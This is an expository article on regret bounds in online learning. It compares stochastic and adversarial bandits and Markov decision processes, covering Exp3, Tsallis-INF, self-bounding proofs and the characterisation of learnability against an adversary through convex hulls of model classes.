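# Stochastic and adversarial regret in structured reinforcement learning: when the gap is large and how it is measured

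## Regret in a fixed environment and against an adversary

In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out how to act by trying actions, observing the results and adjusting. Theorists usually measure how fast it learns by its *regret*, which is roughly the reward it missed by not knowing the best choice from the start. They study regret in two settings. In the stochastic setting, one unknown environment stays fixed throughout the interaction, so every observation is evidence about the same environment. In the adversarial setting, an opponent may change the environment every round. Designing for an opponent is safer, since real conditions drift and may not drift slowly. This adds little regret for some families of environments, but exponentially more for others, including the most standard model in reinforcement learning.

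### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest problem of this kind is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one of N arms and receives a reward between 0 and 1, but does not see what rewards the other arms would have given. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives the example of a doctor, who sees how a patient responds to one treatment but not how the same patient would have responded to another.

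The learner therefore sometimes has to pull arms that look worse. In a two-arm example, arm 1 always pays 1/2, while arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. Suppose a learner tries each arm once and from then on pulls whichever has the better average. With probability 1/4, the first pull of arm 2 pays nothing. The learner then never pulls it again and loses 1/4 per round on average.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner chooses a plan, called a *policy*, rather than a single action as in a bandit. An episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner is in one of S states and takes one of A actions. It then collects a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, the action and the step. A tabular MDP has no further structure, so a table of probabilities and rewards describes it completely. A Markov policy depends only on the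 current state and step, while a history-dependent policy can use everything that has happened in the episode. In a single fixed MDP the extra memory doesn't help, because working backwards from the last step always produces an optimal Markov policy. If the MDP changes between episodes, memory can help, because the early steps of an episode may reveal which MDP is in force.

There are far too many policies to treat each one as an arm: A^(SH) deterministic Markov policies, or 2^100 for 2 actions, 10 states and 10 steps. The learner can do better because it sees the *trajectory*, the full list of states, actions and rewards in the episode. Foster and Rakhlin illustrate the difference with a "combination lock". At every state, one of two actions moves forward and the other leads to a dead end, and only the last step gives a reward. Random play opens a lock of 20 steps about once in a million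 episodes. A learner that remembers where it went wrong fails at most 20 times, because each failure reveals the right action at one more state.

### One protocol and one measure of cost

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, set out a protocol that covers both problems, and Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues (2022), in *On the Complexity of Adversarial Decision Making*, gave it an adversary. In each round t = 1, …, T:

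1. The learner picks a decision πₜ from a decision space Π, usually at random from some distribution pₜ.
2. Nature picks a model Mₜ from a model class ℳ.
3. Nature draws a reward rₜ and an observation oₜ from Mₜ(πₜ), and the learner sees both.

A model gives the distribution of reward and observation for every decision. In a bandit, the decision is an arm and the learner observes only the reward. In reinforcement learning, a round is one episode, the decision is a policy, the reward is the episode's total reward (scaled to lie between 0 and 1), and the observation is the trajectory. The learner knows the class ℳ of possible models in advance. This class encodes the problem's structure. For example, it might contain only models with linear reward functions, or only MDPs with S states. In the stochastic setting, the model Mₜ is the same unknown M in every round. In the adversarial setting,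 an adversary chooses Mₜ in each round, and may know the distribution pₜ from which the learner draws its decision, but not the decision itself.

Write f(M, π) for the average reward of decision π under model M. The regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = max over π in Π of Σₜ [ f(Mₜ, π) − f(Mₜ, πₜ) ],

averaged over the learner's own random draws. With a single fixed model this becomes T · max f(M, π) − Σₜ f(M, πₜ), the shortfall against the truly best decision.

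Regret compares the learner with one fixed decision, even when the environment keeps changing, because the best decision in each separate round is too strong a benchmark. Suppose there are two arms and a fair coin decides each round which one pays 1 and which pays 0. Over T rounds, every learner earns T/2 on average, while the best round-by-round sequence earns T. Regret against that sequence would average T/2 for every algorithm, so it couldn't be used to distinguish good algorithms from bad ones. The better of the two fixed arms earns only about 0.4√T more than T/2 on average, or 40 extra over 10,000 rounds, and a learner can hope to stay close to that. However, low regret means little when no fixed decision does well. This problem is less severe in reinforcement learning, because a fixed policy already reacts to the states it meets.

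An algorithm can always be lucky on one particular environment, so theorists mostly study *minimax regret*, the regret of the best algorithm on the worst case:

- fixed environment: min over algorithms, max over M in ℳ, of the expected Reg(T);
- adversary: min over algorithms, max over adversaries that pick from ℳ, of the expected Reg(T).

Minimax regret against an adversary is at least as large as in a fixed environment, because the adversary can choose the same model in every round. The size of the gap depends on the model class ℳ.

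An *oblivious* adversary chooses its whole sequence of models before the first round, while an *adaptive* adversary can react to what the learner has done. Regret against an adaptive adversary is still measured on the models it actually played, even if it would have played others against a learner who stuck to one arm. With an oblivious adversary, the best fixed decision is settled in advance. With an adaptive one, it can depend on chance events during play, so bounding the average regret against each fixed decision is not enough. The distinction matters less for learnability. Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits*, call a class learnable if some algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than T, and they prove that for bandits with noisy rewards the same classes are learnable against both kinds of adversary.

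Settings also differ in what the learner observes. Under *bandit feedback* it observes only the outcome of its own decision, while under *full feedback* it observes the round's whole model afterwards, which shows what every other decision would have brought.

### Hedge and Exp3

Even with full feedback, a learner can have linear regret against an adversary. Suppose there are two arms, and the learner always plays the one with the higher total reward so far, choosing arm 1 when they tie. The reward is 1 for arm 2 in odd rounds and for arm 1 in even rounds, and 0 otherwise. In round 1 the totals tie, so the learner plays arm 1 and gets nothing. In round 2 arm 2 is ahead, so the learner switches to it and again gets nothing, and the totals are tied again. This repeats, so after T rounds the learner has earned 0, while playing either arm throughout would have earned about T/2.

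An opponent who knows any deterministic rule can compute its next choice and put the reward on the other arm, even if the opponent has to fix the whole sequence of rewards in advance. This applies to UCB ("upper confidence bound"), a standard method for fixed environments, which plays the arm with the highest plausible mean. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) reports that its adversarial regret is linear in T. The learner therefore has to randomise, and *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) takes that as its starting point for the adversarial case.

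The classic way to do so under full feedback is *exponential weights*, also known as Hedge. It works with losses (1 minus the reward) and a learning rate η:

1. Give each of the N decisions a weight of 1.
2. Play a decision at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Look at the loss ℓ(i) of every decision i, and multiply its weight by exp(−η ℓ(i)).

The analysis follows the total weight W. It starts at N, and it ends no lower than the final weight of the best decision, exp(−ηL), where L is that decision's total loss. Meanwhile each round shrinks W by a factor of at most exp(−η · (learner's expected loss) + η²/8), by a standard inequality for bounded random variables. Setting the two against each other gives

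regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the learner slow to drop bad decisions, and a large one makes it change decisions too readily. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives regret of at most √(T ln N / 2). Over 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 59 with two decisions and 263 with a million. The argument requires no assumption about where the losses come from.

Exp3 adapts Hedge to bandit feedback, where the learner sees only one of the N losses each round. After playing arm i, the learner estimates that arm's loss as ℓ(i)/p(i), where p(i) is the probability with which it chose i, and every other arm's loss as 0. It then updates the weights as Hedge does. The estimates are right on average. If an arm has loss 0.6 and the learner plays it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 6 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.6.

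Those occasional large estimates increase the regret bound. When losses can exceed 1, the term ηT/8 in the analysis of Hedge becomes η/2 times the sum over rounds of Σᵢ p(i) · (estimate of ℓ(i))². The expected value of the inner sum is Σᵢ ℓ(i)², which is at most N. So the expected regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηNT/2, and the best η reduces this to √(2NT ln N) when the number of rounds is known. When it is unknown, the leading factor rises from √2 to 2. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) matches this factor of 2 with constant expected computing time per round.

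*Online Learning* (2019) describes bandit feedback as increasing the regret bound by only a factor of √N, where N is the number of arms. That increase is mild with two arms, but with a million arms and 10,000 rounds the bound exceeds 500,000, even though no learner could lose more than 10,000. Exp3 cannot use structure, so it has to learn about each arm separately.

Exp3's guarantee also holds only in expectation. Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues point out that Exp3 can suffer linear regret with constant probability, so work on adaptive adversaries uses variants whose regret varies less. Hanneke and Wang, for example, use Exp3-IX.

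The bound √(NT log N) is within a factor of order √(log N) of the best possible, because no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(NT), even in a fixed environment. In Foster and Rakhlin's proof, arm 1's mean exceeds the others by a margin Δ, a small multiple of √(N/T). A learner that plays arm 1 less than half the time loses at least ΔT/2. If it plays arm 1 more than that, some other arm gets fewer than about T/(2N) pulls. Raising that arm's mean by 2Δ makes it the best one. Detecting the change would take on the order of 1/Δ² pulls, more than the learner gives that arm, so it plays much as before and again loses on the order of ΔT, which is √(NT). More elaborate variants of Exp3 remove the logarithm and achieve this order against an adversary, so for unstructured bandits an adversary raises minimax regret by at most a constant factor.

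### One bandit, first fixed and then changing

Minimax regret can hide how differently the same algorithm performs in the two settings. In model A, the two-arm bandit from above, arm 1 gives a reward of 1/2 and arm 2 gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4. Model B is the same except that this probability is 1/4. Over T = 10,000 rounds, the learner pulls each arm 50 times, then commits to the arm with the higher average reward for the remaining 9,900.

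This strategy works well in a fixed environment. The 50 pulls of the wrong arm add 50 × 1/4 = 12.5 to the regret. The chance that arm 2's average lands on the wrong side of 1/2 is at most exp(−2 · 50 · (1/4)²), or about 0.002. Committing to the wrong arm would add 9,900 × 1/4 = 2,475, so this risk adds less than 5 to the expected regret. The total is about 17 at most, whether the model is A or B.

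If an oblivious adversary plays A for the first 100 rounds and B afterwards, the learner almost certainly commits to arm 2. It collects a reward of 62.5 while exploring and 9,900 × 1/4 = 2,475 after that. Always playing arm 1 would have collected 5,000.

| Environment | Best fixed arm earns | Regret of explore-then-commit | Guarantee of Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in every round | 7,500 | at most about 17 | at most 167 |
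| B in every round | 5,000 | at most about 17 | at most 167 |
| A for 100 rounds, then B | 5,000 | about 2,460 | at most 167 |

Exp3's guarantee is the same in every row and would be the same for any other sequence, but it is ten times worse than what the simple strategy achieves in a fixed environment.

### Three things a gap can mean

A gap between the stochastic and adversarial settings can mean any of three things. The starkest is that a class is learnable in a fixed environment but not against an adversary. Hanneke and Wang give an example in which the arms are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the class contains every model where half the arms give a reward of 1 and the other half give 0. In a fixed environment, the learner can try arms at random until one gives a reward of 1, which takes two tries on average, and then keep choosing that arm. An adversary can pick a secret arm and two models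 that both give a reward of 1 at that arm but are exact opposites everywhere else, then choose between the models by a fair coin toss each round. Every other arm then gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. The learner cannot find the secret arm among infinitely many, so its regret over T rounds is T/2.

Even when both settings are learnable in principle, there can be a gap in how regret depends on the size of the problem. Tabular MDPs are the main case. For a fixed MDP, regret is on the order of √(HSAT), up to logarithms and powers of H, according to Foster, Kakade and colleagues. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring constants, average regret falls below 0.1 per episode after about 20,000 episodes. Against an adversary, one can run Exp3 with the 2^100 policies as arms. Its regret grows more slowly than T, but the bound reaches 0.1 per episode only after about 10^34 episodes.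 A better algorithm might lower that figure, but not enough to matter, because Foster, Rakhlin and colleagues recover a lower bound, due to Liu and colleagues, that is exponential for every algorithm when the adversary may choose any tabular MDP in each episode.

The mildest gap is in how regret grows with T on easy problems. If one arm leads by a fixed margin in a fixed environment, regret can grow as slowly as log T, whereas the guarantee against an adversary stays at √T. Minimax regret does not reflect this difference, because the worst fixed environment has a margin of about √(N/T), which shrinks as T grows. In the two-model example above, the margin is always 1/4 in a fixed environment, so the hard case of a small margin never arises. An adversary can create it by choosing between A and B at random in nearly equal shares, which leaves arm 2 ahead or behind by an arbitrarily small margin.

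## Logarithmic and square-root regret: the gap on easy problems

For a bandit with N arms, stochastic and adversarial regret differ by more than a constant factor only on easy problems. If the best arm leads every other arm by at least Δ, a learner in the stochastic setting can keep its regret to the order of N log T / Δ, while an adversary can still force regret of order √(NT).

### What a margin is worth

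Suppose arm 1 has a mean reward of 0.5, arm 2 has a mean of 0.6, and there are T = 1,000,000 rounds, so the gap Δ is 0.1. Playing arm 1 throughout gives a regret of 100,000. A learner that knew the gap could pull each arm n times and then commit to the arm with the higher average. The probability that the averages are in the wrong order is at most exp(−nΔ²). With n = (ln T)/Δ², which is 1,382 here, this bound is one in a million. Exploring adds 1,382 × 0.1 = 138 to the regret, and the risk of committing to the wrong arm adds at most 0.1. The logarithm appears because a wrong commitment can add up to ΔT to the regret, so the learner has to reduce its probability to about 1/T.

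For comparison, √(NT) is 1,414. Over 100 million rounds it would be 14,142, while (ln T)/Δ would only be 184.

The learner doesn't have to know the margin. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) analyses Successive Elimination, which pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. An arm with margin Δ is pulled on the order of (log T)/Δ² times before it is dropped, and each pull adds Δ to the regret. Regret is therefore of order (log T)/Δ per suboptimal arm, with a larger constant than in the calculation above. It can't be made much lower. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) adapts a lower bound of Lai and Robbins to show that when the means are close to 1/2, regret eventually reaches about (ln T)/(2Δ) per suboptimal arm, which is 69 in the example.

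### The hardest margin

The bound (ln T)/Δ grows without limit as Δ shrinks, but regret does not, because playing the wrong arm throughout costs only ΔT. With two arms and a million rounds:

| Margin Δ | Cost of the wrong arm throughout, ΔT | (ln T)/Δ | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 28 | 28 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 138 | 138 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,382 | 1,382 |
| 0.0037 | 3,700 | 3,734 | 3,700 |
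| 0.001 | 1,000 | 13,816 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 138,155 | 100 |

The peak is where the two regret terms are equal. With N arms, this happens at a margin of √(N log T / T), which gives regret of order √(NT log T). This calculation is slightly too pessimistic. The hardest margin is about √(N/T), or 0.0014 in the example. The √(NT) lower bound uses this margin because the learner can't reliably detect it with about T/N pulls per arm. *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives that bound with an explicit, rather loose constant, stating that every algorithm has regret of at least √(NT)/24 in some environment.

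### Margins in Markov decision processes

In an MDP, the margin Δ of action a in state s at step h is the reward the learner loses by taking a there and playing optimally afterwards. *Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound in which each suboptimal choice contributes about V(log T)/Δ, where V measures the randomness of an episode's total reward. When total reward can reach H, V contributes a factor of at most H² up to logarithms, compared with factors between H³ and H⁶ in earlier analyses. A lower bound matches this part of the result up to logarithms, and the algorithm that achieves the bound is also close to minimax optimal.

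Rarely visited states matter, although minimax analyses can often neglect them. Over a long enough run, the learner has to test the bad actions in each state on the order of (log T)/Δ² times, however seldom it reaches that state, so V has to be the variance given that the learner reaches a particular state, not an average over all episodes.

The bound also contains a term of SAH⁴ · max(S, H) · log T that does not depend on the margins. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this term alone is about 28 million after a million episodes, ignoring constants, even though no learner could lose more than 10 million. Current proofs therefore give useful logarithmic regret bounds for MDPs only over very long runs.

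Similar results exist for linear MDPs, where the transition probabilities are linear in d known features and the number of states may be infinite. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2026), in *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, reduce the leading term of the regret bound from d³H⁵/Δ to d²H³/Δ, where Δ is the smallest positive margin. They also prove that every algorithm must incur dH³(log T)/Δ on some linear MDP, leaving a factor of d between the upper and lower bounds. They show that d²H³/Δ is unavoidable for a broad class of algorithms that explore by adding bonuses to uncertain estimates, so removing the extra factor, if possible, would require a different way of exploring.

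### One algorithm for both settings

Ideally, a learner that doesn't know whether its environment is fixed would have logarithmic regret if it is and √T regret if it is not. Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could achieve both. UCB has linear regret against an adversary, and the original Exp3, which always keeps some uniform exploration, has regret of order √T even in a fixed environment.

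Their algorithm, SAO, starts by assuming that the environment is fixed. With two arms it works as follows:

1. Pull the arms at random until one is clearly ahead. Call the number of rounds this takes τ.
2. From then on mostly play the leader, but in round t pull the other arm with probability τ/(2t).
3. After every round, check that the leader's advantage is still about as large as it was at the end of step 1. Also check, for each arm, that the plain average of the observed rewards agrees with an average that weights each reward by 1/probability, as Exp3 does.
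4. If a check fails, switch permanently to a variant of Exp3.

The checks must be loose enough that a fixed environment passes them, even though the learner rarely samples the second arm, and strict enough that an adversary who passes them can't do much damage. Bubeck and Slivkins call it surprising that the checks can do both. For N arms, SAO's regret is of order (N/Δ) log² T in a fixed environment and √(NT) log^1.5 T against an adversary, with an extra factor of log N in both. They describe SAO as only a theoretical proof of concept.

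Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, Tsallis-INF, reaches the optimal rates, (log T)/Δ per suboptimal arm and √(NT), without any checks or switching. It estimates losses as Exp3 does and differs only in how it turns the totals into probabilities. If L(i) is the estimated total loss of arm i, the learner plays it with probability

p(i) = 4 / (η(L(i) − x))²,

where η = 2/√t and x is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In Exp3 the probability of an arm falls exponentially as the arm drops behind, but here it falls only with the square of the distance.

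The square produces the right amount of exploration. In a fixed environment, an arm with margin Δ is about Δt behind after t rounds, so the formula gives it a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). With a margin of 0.1, that is 1% after 10,000 rounds and 0.01% after a million. Adding up these probabilities over T rounds gives (ln T)/Δ² pulls, which is about the number needed to identify the better arm. Zimmert and Seldin show that other powers would require tuning the algorithm to the unknown margins.

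For the example with two arms, a margin of 0.1 and a million rounds, the theorem guarantees regret of at most 747 in the fixed environment and 5,658 against an adversary. Exp3's guarantee against an adversary is better here, at 1,665 when T is known, but it doesn't improve when the environment is fixed.

### The self-bounding argument

The proof that one algorithm has both rates is short once a certain bound has been proved. The version below follows *Simultaneously Learning Stochastic and Adversarial Episodic MDPs with Known Transition* (Jin and Luo, 2020). Here pₜ(i) is the probability of playing arm i in round t, i* is the best arm and B is a constant.

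1. For every sequence of losses, Tsallis-INF satisfies Reg ≤ B · Σₜ Σ_{i≠i*} √(pₜ(i)/t), on average over the random draws.
2. Against an adversary, the square roots of N probabilities add up to at most √N, and the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T. Hence Reg ≤ 2B√(NT).
3. In a fixed environment, regret also has an exact expression: Reg = Σₜ Σ_{i≠i*} Δᵢ pₜ(i).
4. Write Reg as 2Reg − Reg. Bounding 2Reg with the square roots and replacing the subtracted Reg by the exact expression gives Reg ≤ Σₜ Σ_{i≠i*} [2B√(pₜ(i)/t) − Δᵢpₜ(i)].
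5. Whatever value pₜ(i) takes, the bracket is at most B²/(Δᵢt).
6. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is at most 1 + ln T, so Reg ≤ B² (1 + ln T) Σ_{i≠i*} 1/Δᵢ.

The name "self-bounding" refers to the regret appearing on both sides of the inequality. Suppose the learner keeps playing one bad arm with constant probability p. Its regret is ΔpT by the exact expression, but at most 2B√(pT) by the square-root bound. Both can hold only if p is at most 4B²/(Δ²T), so a learner with this kind of adversarial guarantee can't keep playing a bad arm in a fixed environment.

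The argument requires only that the differences between the arms' means stay fixed. The losses need not be independent between rounds, and their general level may move up and down, even in response to the learner. In experiments with such environments, Zimmert and Seldin found almost linear regret for UCB and Thompson Sampling, both standard methods for fixed environments. The argument also holds under limited tampering with the losses. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (2021) recovers the fully adversarial bound as the limit when the tampering is large.

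One weakness is that the proof requires a unique best arm. An arm with margin 0 has no negative term in step 4 to offset its square root, and the proof can leave only one arm out of the sum. Zimmert and Seldin's experiments suggest that the algorithm itself handles ties.

### Extending the argument to MDPs

Jin and Luo extended this to episodic MDPs where losses may be adversarial but transition probabilities are the same in every episode. They describe a policy by the probability q(s, a) that it visits state s and takes action a there. The policy's expected loss is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of q(s, a) times the pair's loss, so the learner can work with these probabilities instead of treating each policy as an arm. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, the learner tracks 200 numbers instead of 2^100 policies.

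In a fixed environment, regret is the sum over suboptimal pairs (s, a) of q(s, a) times the pair's margin, just as in a bandit. If the algorithm satisfies the square-root bound with q in place of p, the rest of the argument still holds. Jin and Luo proved such a bound for known transitions and used it to obtain regret of order log T for random losses and, up to logarithmic factors, √T for adversarial losses.

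When the transitions are unknown, the learner has to estimate them, and the usual analysis adds about √T to the regret bound for estimation errors, which is much larger than a logarithmic bound. *The best of both worlds* (Jin, Huang and Luo, 2021) shows that in the stochastic case the estimation error is at most a fraction of the regret itself plus logarithmic terms, so the same 2Reg − Reg step can handle it. The algorithm re-estimates the transitions whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, and lowers the estimated losses of uncertain pairs to encourage exploration. Its regret is of order log² T when the losses are random, and still √T up to logarithms when they are adversarial.

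The constants are very large. With the same 10 states per step, 2 actions, 10 steps and margins of 0.1, the leading terms of the log² T bound fall below those of the √T bound only after roughly 10^23 episodes. Jin and colleagues note that they could improve the dependence on the size of the MDP with a more complicated algorithm.

A common refinement of the adversarial bound, which *Data- and Variance-dependent Regret Bounds for Online Tabular MDPs* (2026) reviews, replaces √T with √L*, where L* is the total loss of the best action. If L* is 10,000 over a million rounds, √L* is 100, while √T is 1,000. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) combines bounds of this kind with a margin-dependent, polylogarithmic bound for random losses.

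### Adaptive adversaries and best-arm identification

Zimmert and Seldin's guarantee is for *pseudo-regret*, which compares the learner with the arm that is best on average over all the randomness. As explained earlier, this is weaker than a guarantee for expected regret when the adversary is adaptive. Auer and Chiang (2016), in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*, prove that if a learner's regret in fixed environments is at most on the order of (log T)^β for some β < 2, then some adaptive adversary forces expected regret that grows faster than T^0.99, or any other power below 1.

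In this construction, arm 1 always pays 1/2 and arm 2 pays 1 with probability 3/8. The game is divided into on the order of log T phases, each three times as long as the one before. A learner with such low regret can pull arm 2 only about (log T)^β times in total, so in some phase it pulls arm 2 at most about (log T)^(β−1) times. The adversary raises arm 2's probability to 5/8 from that phase on. With so few pulls, the learner misses the change with a probability that shrinks more slowly than any power of 1/T, and when it does, it loses an amount proportional to the length of the phase.

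An oblivious adversary has to leave arm 2 at 5/8 even if the learner notices. The learner then gains from playing the right arm at both stages, and these gains can offset the rare large losses. An adaptive adversary removes the gains by putting arm 2 back to 3/8 as soon as the learner starts pulling it more often.

SAO's log² T is therefore close to the best possible for a learner that also keeps expected regret near √T against adaptive adversaries. The extra logarithm can erase the advantage of a fixed environment. In the running example, with a million rounds and ignoring constants, (ln T)²/Δ is 1,909, while √(NT) is 1,414.

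In *best-arm identification*, the learner only has to name the best arm after T rounds, and the rewards it collects along the way don't count. Here, even being optimal in both the stochastic and adversarial settings is impossible. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Best of both worlds*, and a later version of the paper adds proofs of the main results checked in the proof language Lean. They measure difficulty by a complexity H, where the probability of error falls roughly as exp(−T/H). Let Δ₍ₖ₎ be the margin of the k-th best arm and Δ₍₁₎ the lead of the best arm over the second.

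| Requirement | Complexity H | 200 arms, margins from 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed environment only | max over k of k/Δ₍ₖ₎² | 20,000 |
| Fixed environment, while staying robust to an adversary | (1/Δ₍₁₎) · max over k of k/Δ₍ₖ₎ | 200,000 |
| Adversary | N/Δ₍₁₎² | 2,000,000 |

The last column assumes that an arm's margin grows with the square root of its rank. Up to constants and logarithms, robustness then makes the fixed environment ten times harder, and in general the factor can be as large as √(N/2). When all margins are equal, the three complexities are the same and robustness adds no difficulty.

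The proof compares two environments. In the fixed one, a certain arm is best by a small amount throughout. In the adversarial one, the same arm gives poor rewards early on, enough to leave its total below a rival's, and then behaves as it does in the fixed environment. A learner can tell the two apart only by pulling that arm during the early stretch, when many other arms need testing too. If the learner names the arm with near certainty in the fixed environment, it will too often name it in the adversarial one, where the rival is the right answer. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a simple algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of this compromise. In each round it pulls the arm currently ranked k-th with probability proportional to 1/k.

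## Mixtures of models: how an adversary makes an easy class hard

An adversary must pick each model from the class, but by switching between models at random it can create an environment that behaves like their average and is not in the class. Some classes are easy because every model in them has a structure that averages of the models lack. Knowing such a class can be almost no help to a learner facing an adversary.

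### The mixing argument

Foster and colleagues base their lower bound for the adversarial setting on an adversary that ignores what the learner does. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The adversary fixes some models M₁, …, Mₙ from ℳ and weights λ₁, …, λₙ that add up to 1. In each round it plays Mᵢ with probability λᵢ, independently of all other rounds. It can make all these draws before the first round, so an oblivious adversary can do this too.
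2. The learner never sees which model the adversary drew. If it makes decision π, it sees a reward and an observation with distribution λ₁M₁(π) + … + λₙMₙ(π). The rounds are independent, so the whole interaction has exactly the same probabilities as one in which a single mixed model M̄ = λ₁M₁ + … + λₙMₙ generates every round.
3. If M̄ were the fixed environment, regret would compare the learner with the decision that is best on average under M̄. Against the adversary, regret compares it with the decision that is best for the models actually drawn, which earns at least as much.

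The set of all such mixtures is the *convex hull* of the class, written co(ℳ). Since the adversary can imitate any model in it,

adversarial minimax regret over ℳ ≥ stochastic minimax regret over co(ℳ).

Regret against the adversary can be larger than regret in the fixed mixed model. In the earlier example, where a fair coin decides which of two arms gives reward 1, both arms of the mixed model have mean reward 1/2, so regret in that model is zero. Against the adversary it is about 0.4√T, because one arm ends up with slightly more reward by chance. This difference hardly matters for hard classes, because the hull alone forces much larger regret.

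The convex hull of a model class can be harder to learn than the class itself, even when the class has only two models. In the earlier two-arm bandit, a learner can tell models A and B apart in a few dozen pulls. But if the adversary plays A 51% of the time and B 49%, arm 2's mean reward is only 0.005 higher than arm 1's, and detecting that difference takes on the order of 40,000 pulls.

Mixing adds nothing to some other classes. A class that contains every possible reward distribution for N arms equals its hull. Linear bandits are also closed under mixing, because an average of linear reward functions is linear. Tabular MDPs are not, because a mixture of MDPs is generally a latent MDP, in which the learner plays a whole episode without knowing which MDP it is in.

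### Half of an interval

Mixing has a much larger effect in the earlier example of Hanneke and Wang. The arms are the points of [0, 1], and the class F contains every reward function that equals 1 on a set of total length 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every mean is 0 or 1, so no single model has any noise.

In a fixed environment, a learner that tries arms at random until one gives a reward fails once in expectation, so its expected regret is at most 1 for any T.

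For a secret arm s, the adversary can use these two functions:

- f₁(π) = 1 if π ≤ 1/2 or π = s, and 0 otherwise;
- f₂(π) = 1 if π > 1/2 or π = s, and 0 otherwise.

Adding a single point to a set doesn't change its length, so both functions equal 1 on exactly half the interval and belong to F. Their average is 1 at s and 1/2 at every other arm. If s is 0.3, for example, arm 0.2 has reward 1 only when the adversary plays f₁, arm 0.7 only when it plays f₂, and arm 0.3 in both cases.

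The adversary draws s uniformly from [0, 1] before the first round, then tosses a fair coin each round to choose between f₁ and f₂. Until the learner pulls s, its rewards are fair coin tosses whatever the value of s, so it learns nothing about s from them. Each new pull therefore hits s with probability zero, so the regret is T/2.

No adversary can force more regret than that with this class. A learner that pulls a uniformly random arm every round earns 1/2 per round on average against any function in F, and no arm can earn more than T in total, so the learner's regret is at most T/2. Over a million rounds, minimax regret is therefore exactly 500,000 against an adversary, compared with at most 1 in a fixed environment.

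In the fixed environment, one success proves that an arm is perfect. Under the mixture, it no longer does, because a success shows only which function the adversary used that round. All the randomness that confuses the learner comes from the adversary's coin flips. Against this adversary, a learner that saw the whole function after each round could identify s as the best arm once both functions had appeared, since s is the only arm where both equal 1.

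### The generalized maximin volume

Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, had already found a quantity that separates learnable from unlearnable classes in a fixed environment. They call it the *generalized maximin volume*. For a class F of mean-reward functions and a tolerance α, it is

γ(F, α) = max over p, min over f in F, of the probability that an arm drawn from p is within α of the best arm of f.

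(Strictly, the maximum and minimum are a supremum and an infimum, since the best value may be approached but not attained.) The volume can be understood through a game in which the learner pulls one arm without any prior feedback. The learner announces a distribution p over the arms, an opponent who knows p chooses the worst function in the class, and the learner draws an arm from p. The volume is the highest probability of drawing a nearly optimal arm that the learner can guarantee.

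In the half-interval class, a uniform draw succeeds with probability 1/2. No distribution p guarantees more, because for every f in the class, 1 − f is also in the class. The two functions share no good arms, so p puts at most half its weight on the good arms of one of them. So γ(F, α) = 1/2.

On the convex hull, the volume is zero for every α below 1/2. Any p gives no weight to some arms, and the opponent can make one of these the secret arm of the average function above, so a blind pull succeeds with probability zero.

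The two theorems differ only in the set of functions to which they apply the volume:

- In a fixed environment, F is learnable exactly when γ(F, α) > 0 for every α between 0 and 1.
- Against an adversary, F is learnable exactly when γ(co(F), α) > 0 for every α between 0 and 1.

Both theorems allow any noise that keeps rewards between 0 and 1 and gives each arm the right mean.

Together, the two theorems imply that a learner can succeed against every adversary that plays from F exactly when it can succeed in every fixed environment in co(F). An adversary therefore can't make a class unlearnable unless randomly mixing the models in that class already does.

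Since the hull contains F, the opponent in the blind-pull game has more choice there, and the volume can only fall. For α below 1/2, four classes compare as follows:

| Class | γ(F, α) | γ(co(F), α) | Fixed environment | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N arms, any rewards | 1/N | 1/N | learnable | learnable |
| Arms in [0, 1], rewards differ by at most the distance between arms | about 2α | about 2α | learnable | learnable |
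| Arms in [0, 1], reward 1 on exactly half, 0 elsewhere | 1/2 | 0 | learnable | not learnable |
| Arms in [0, 1], reward 1 at a single arm, 0 elsewhere | 0 | 0 | not learnable | not learnable |

If the number of arms N is finite, an arm drawn uniformly at random is optimal with probability at least 1/N for any reward function, including any average of reward functions. An adversary can therefore make such a class harder to learn, but not impossible.

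The second class consists of *Lipschitz* functions, whose values at any two arms differ by at most the distance between the arms. Its volume is positive because arms close to a good arm are also good. Every arm is within 0.05 of one of the ten arms 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, so one of those ten always has a reward within 0.05 of the best. Averages of Lipschitz functions are also Lipschitz, so an adversary gains nothing by mixing them. Over a million rounds, Exp3 on a grid of 50 arms has regret of at most about 29,800, including 10,000 to allow for the best arm lying between grid points.

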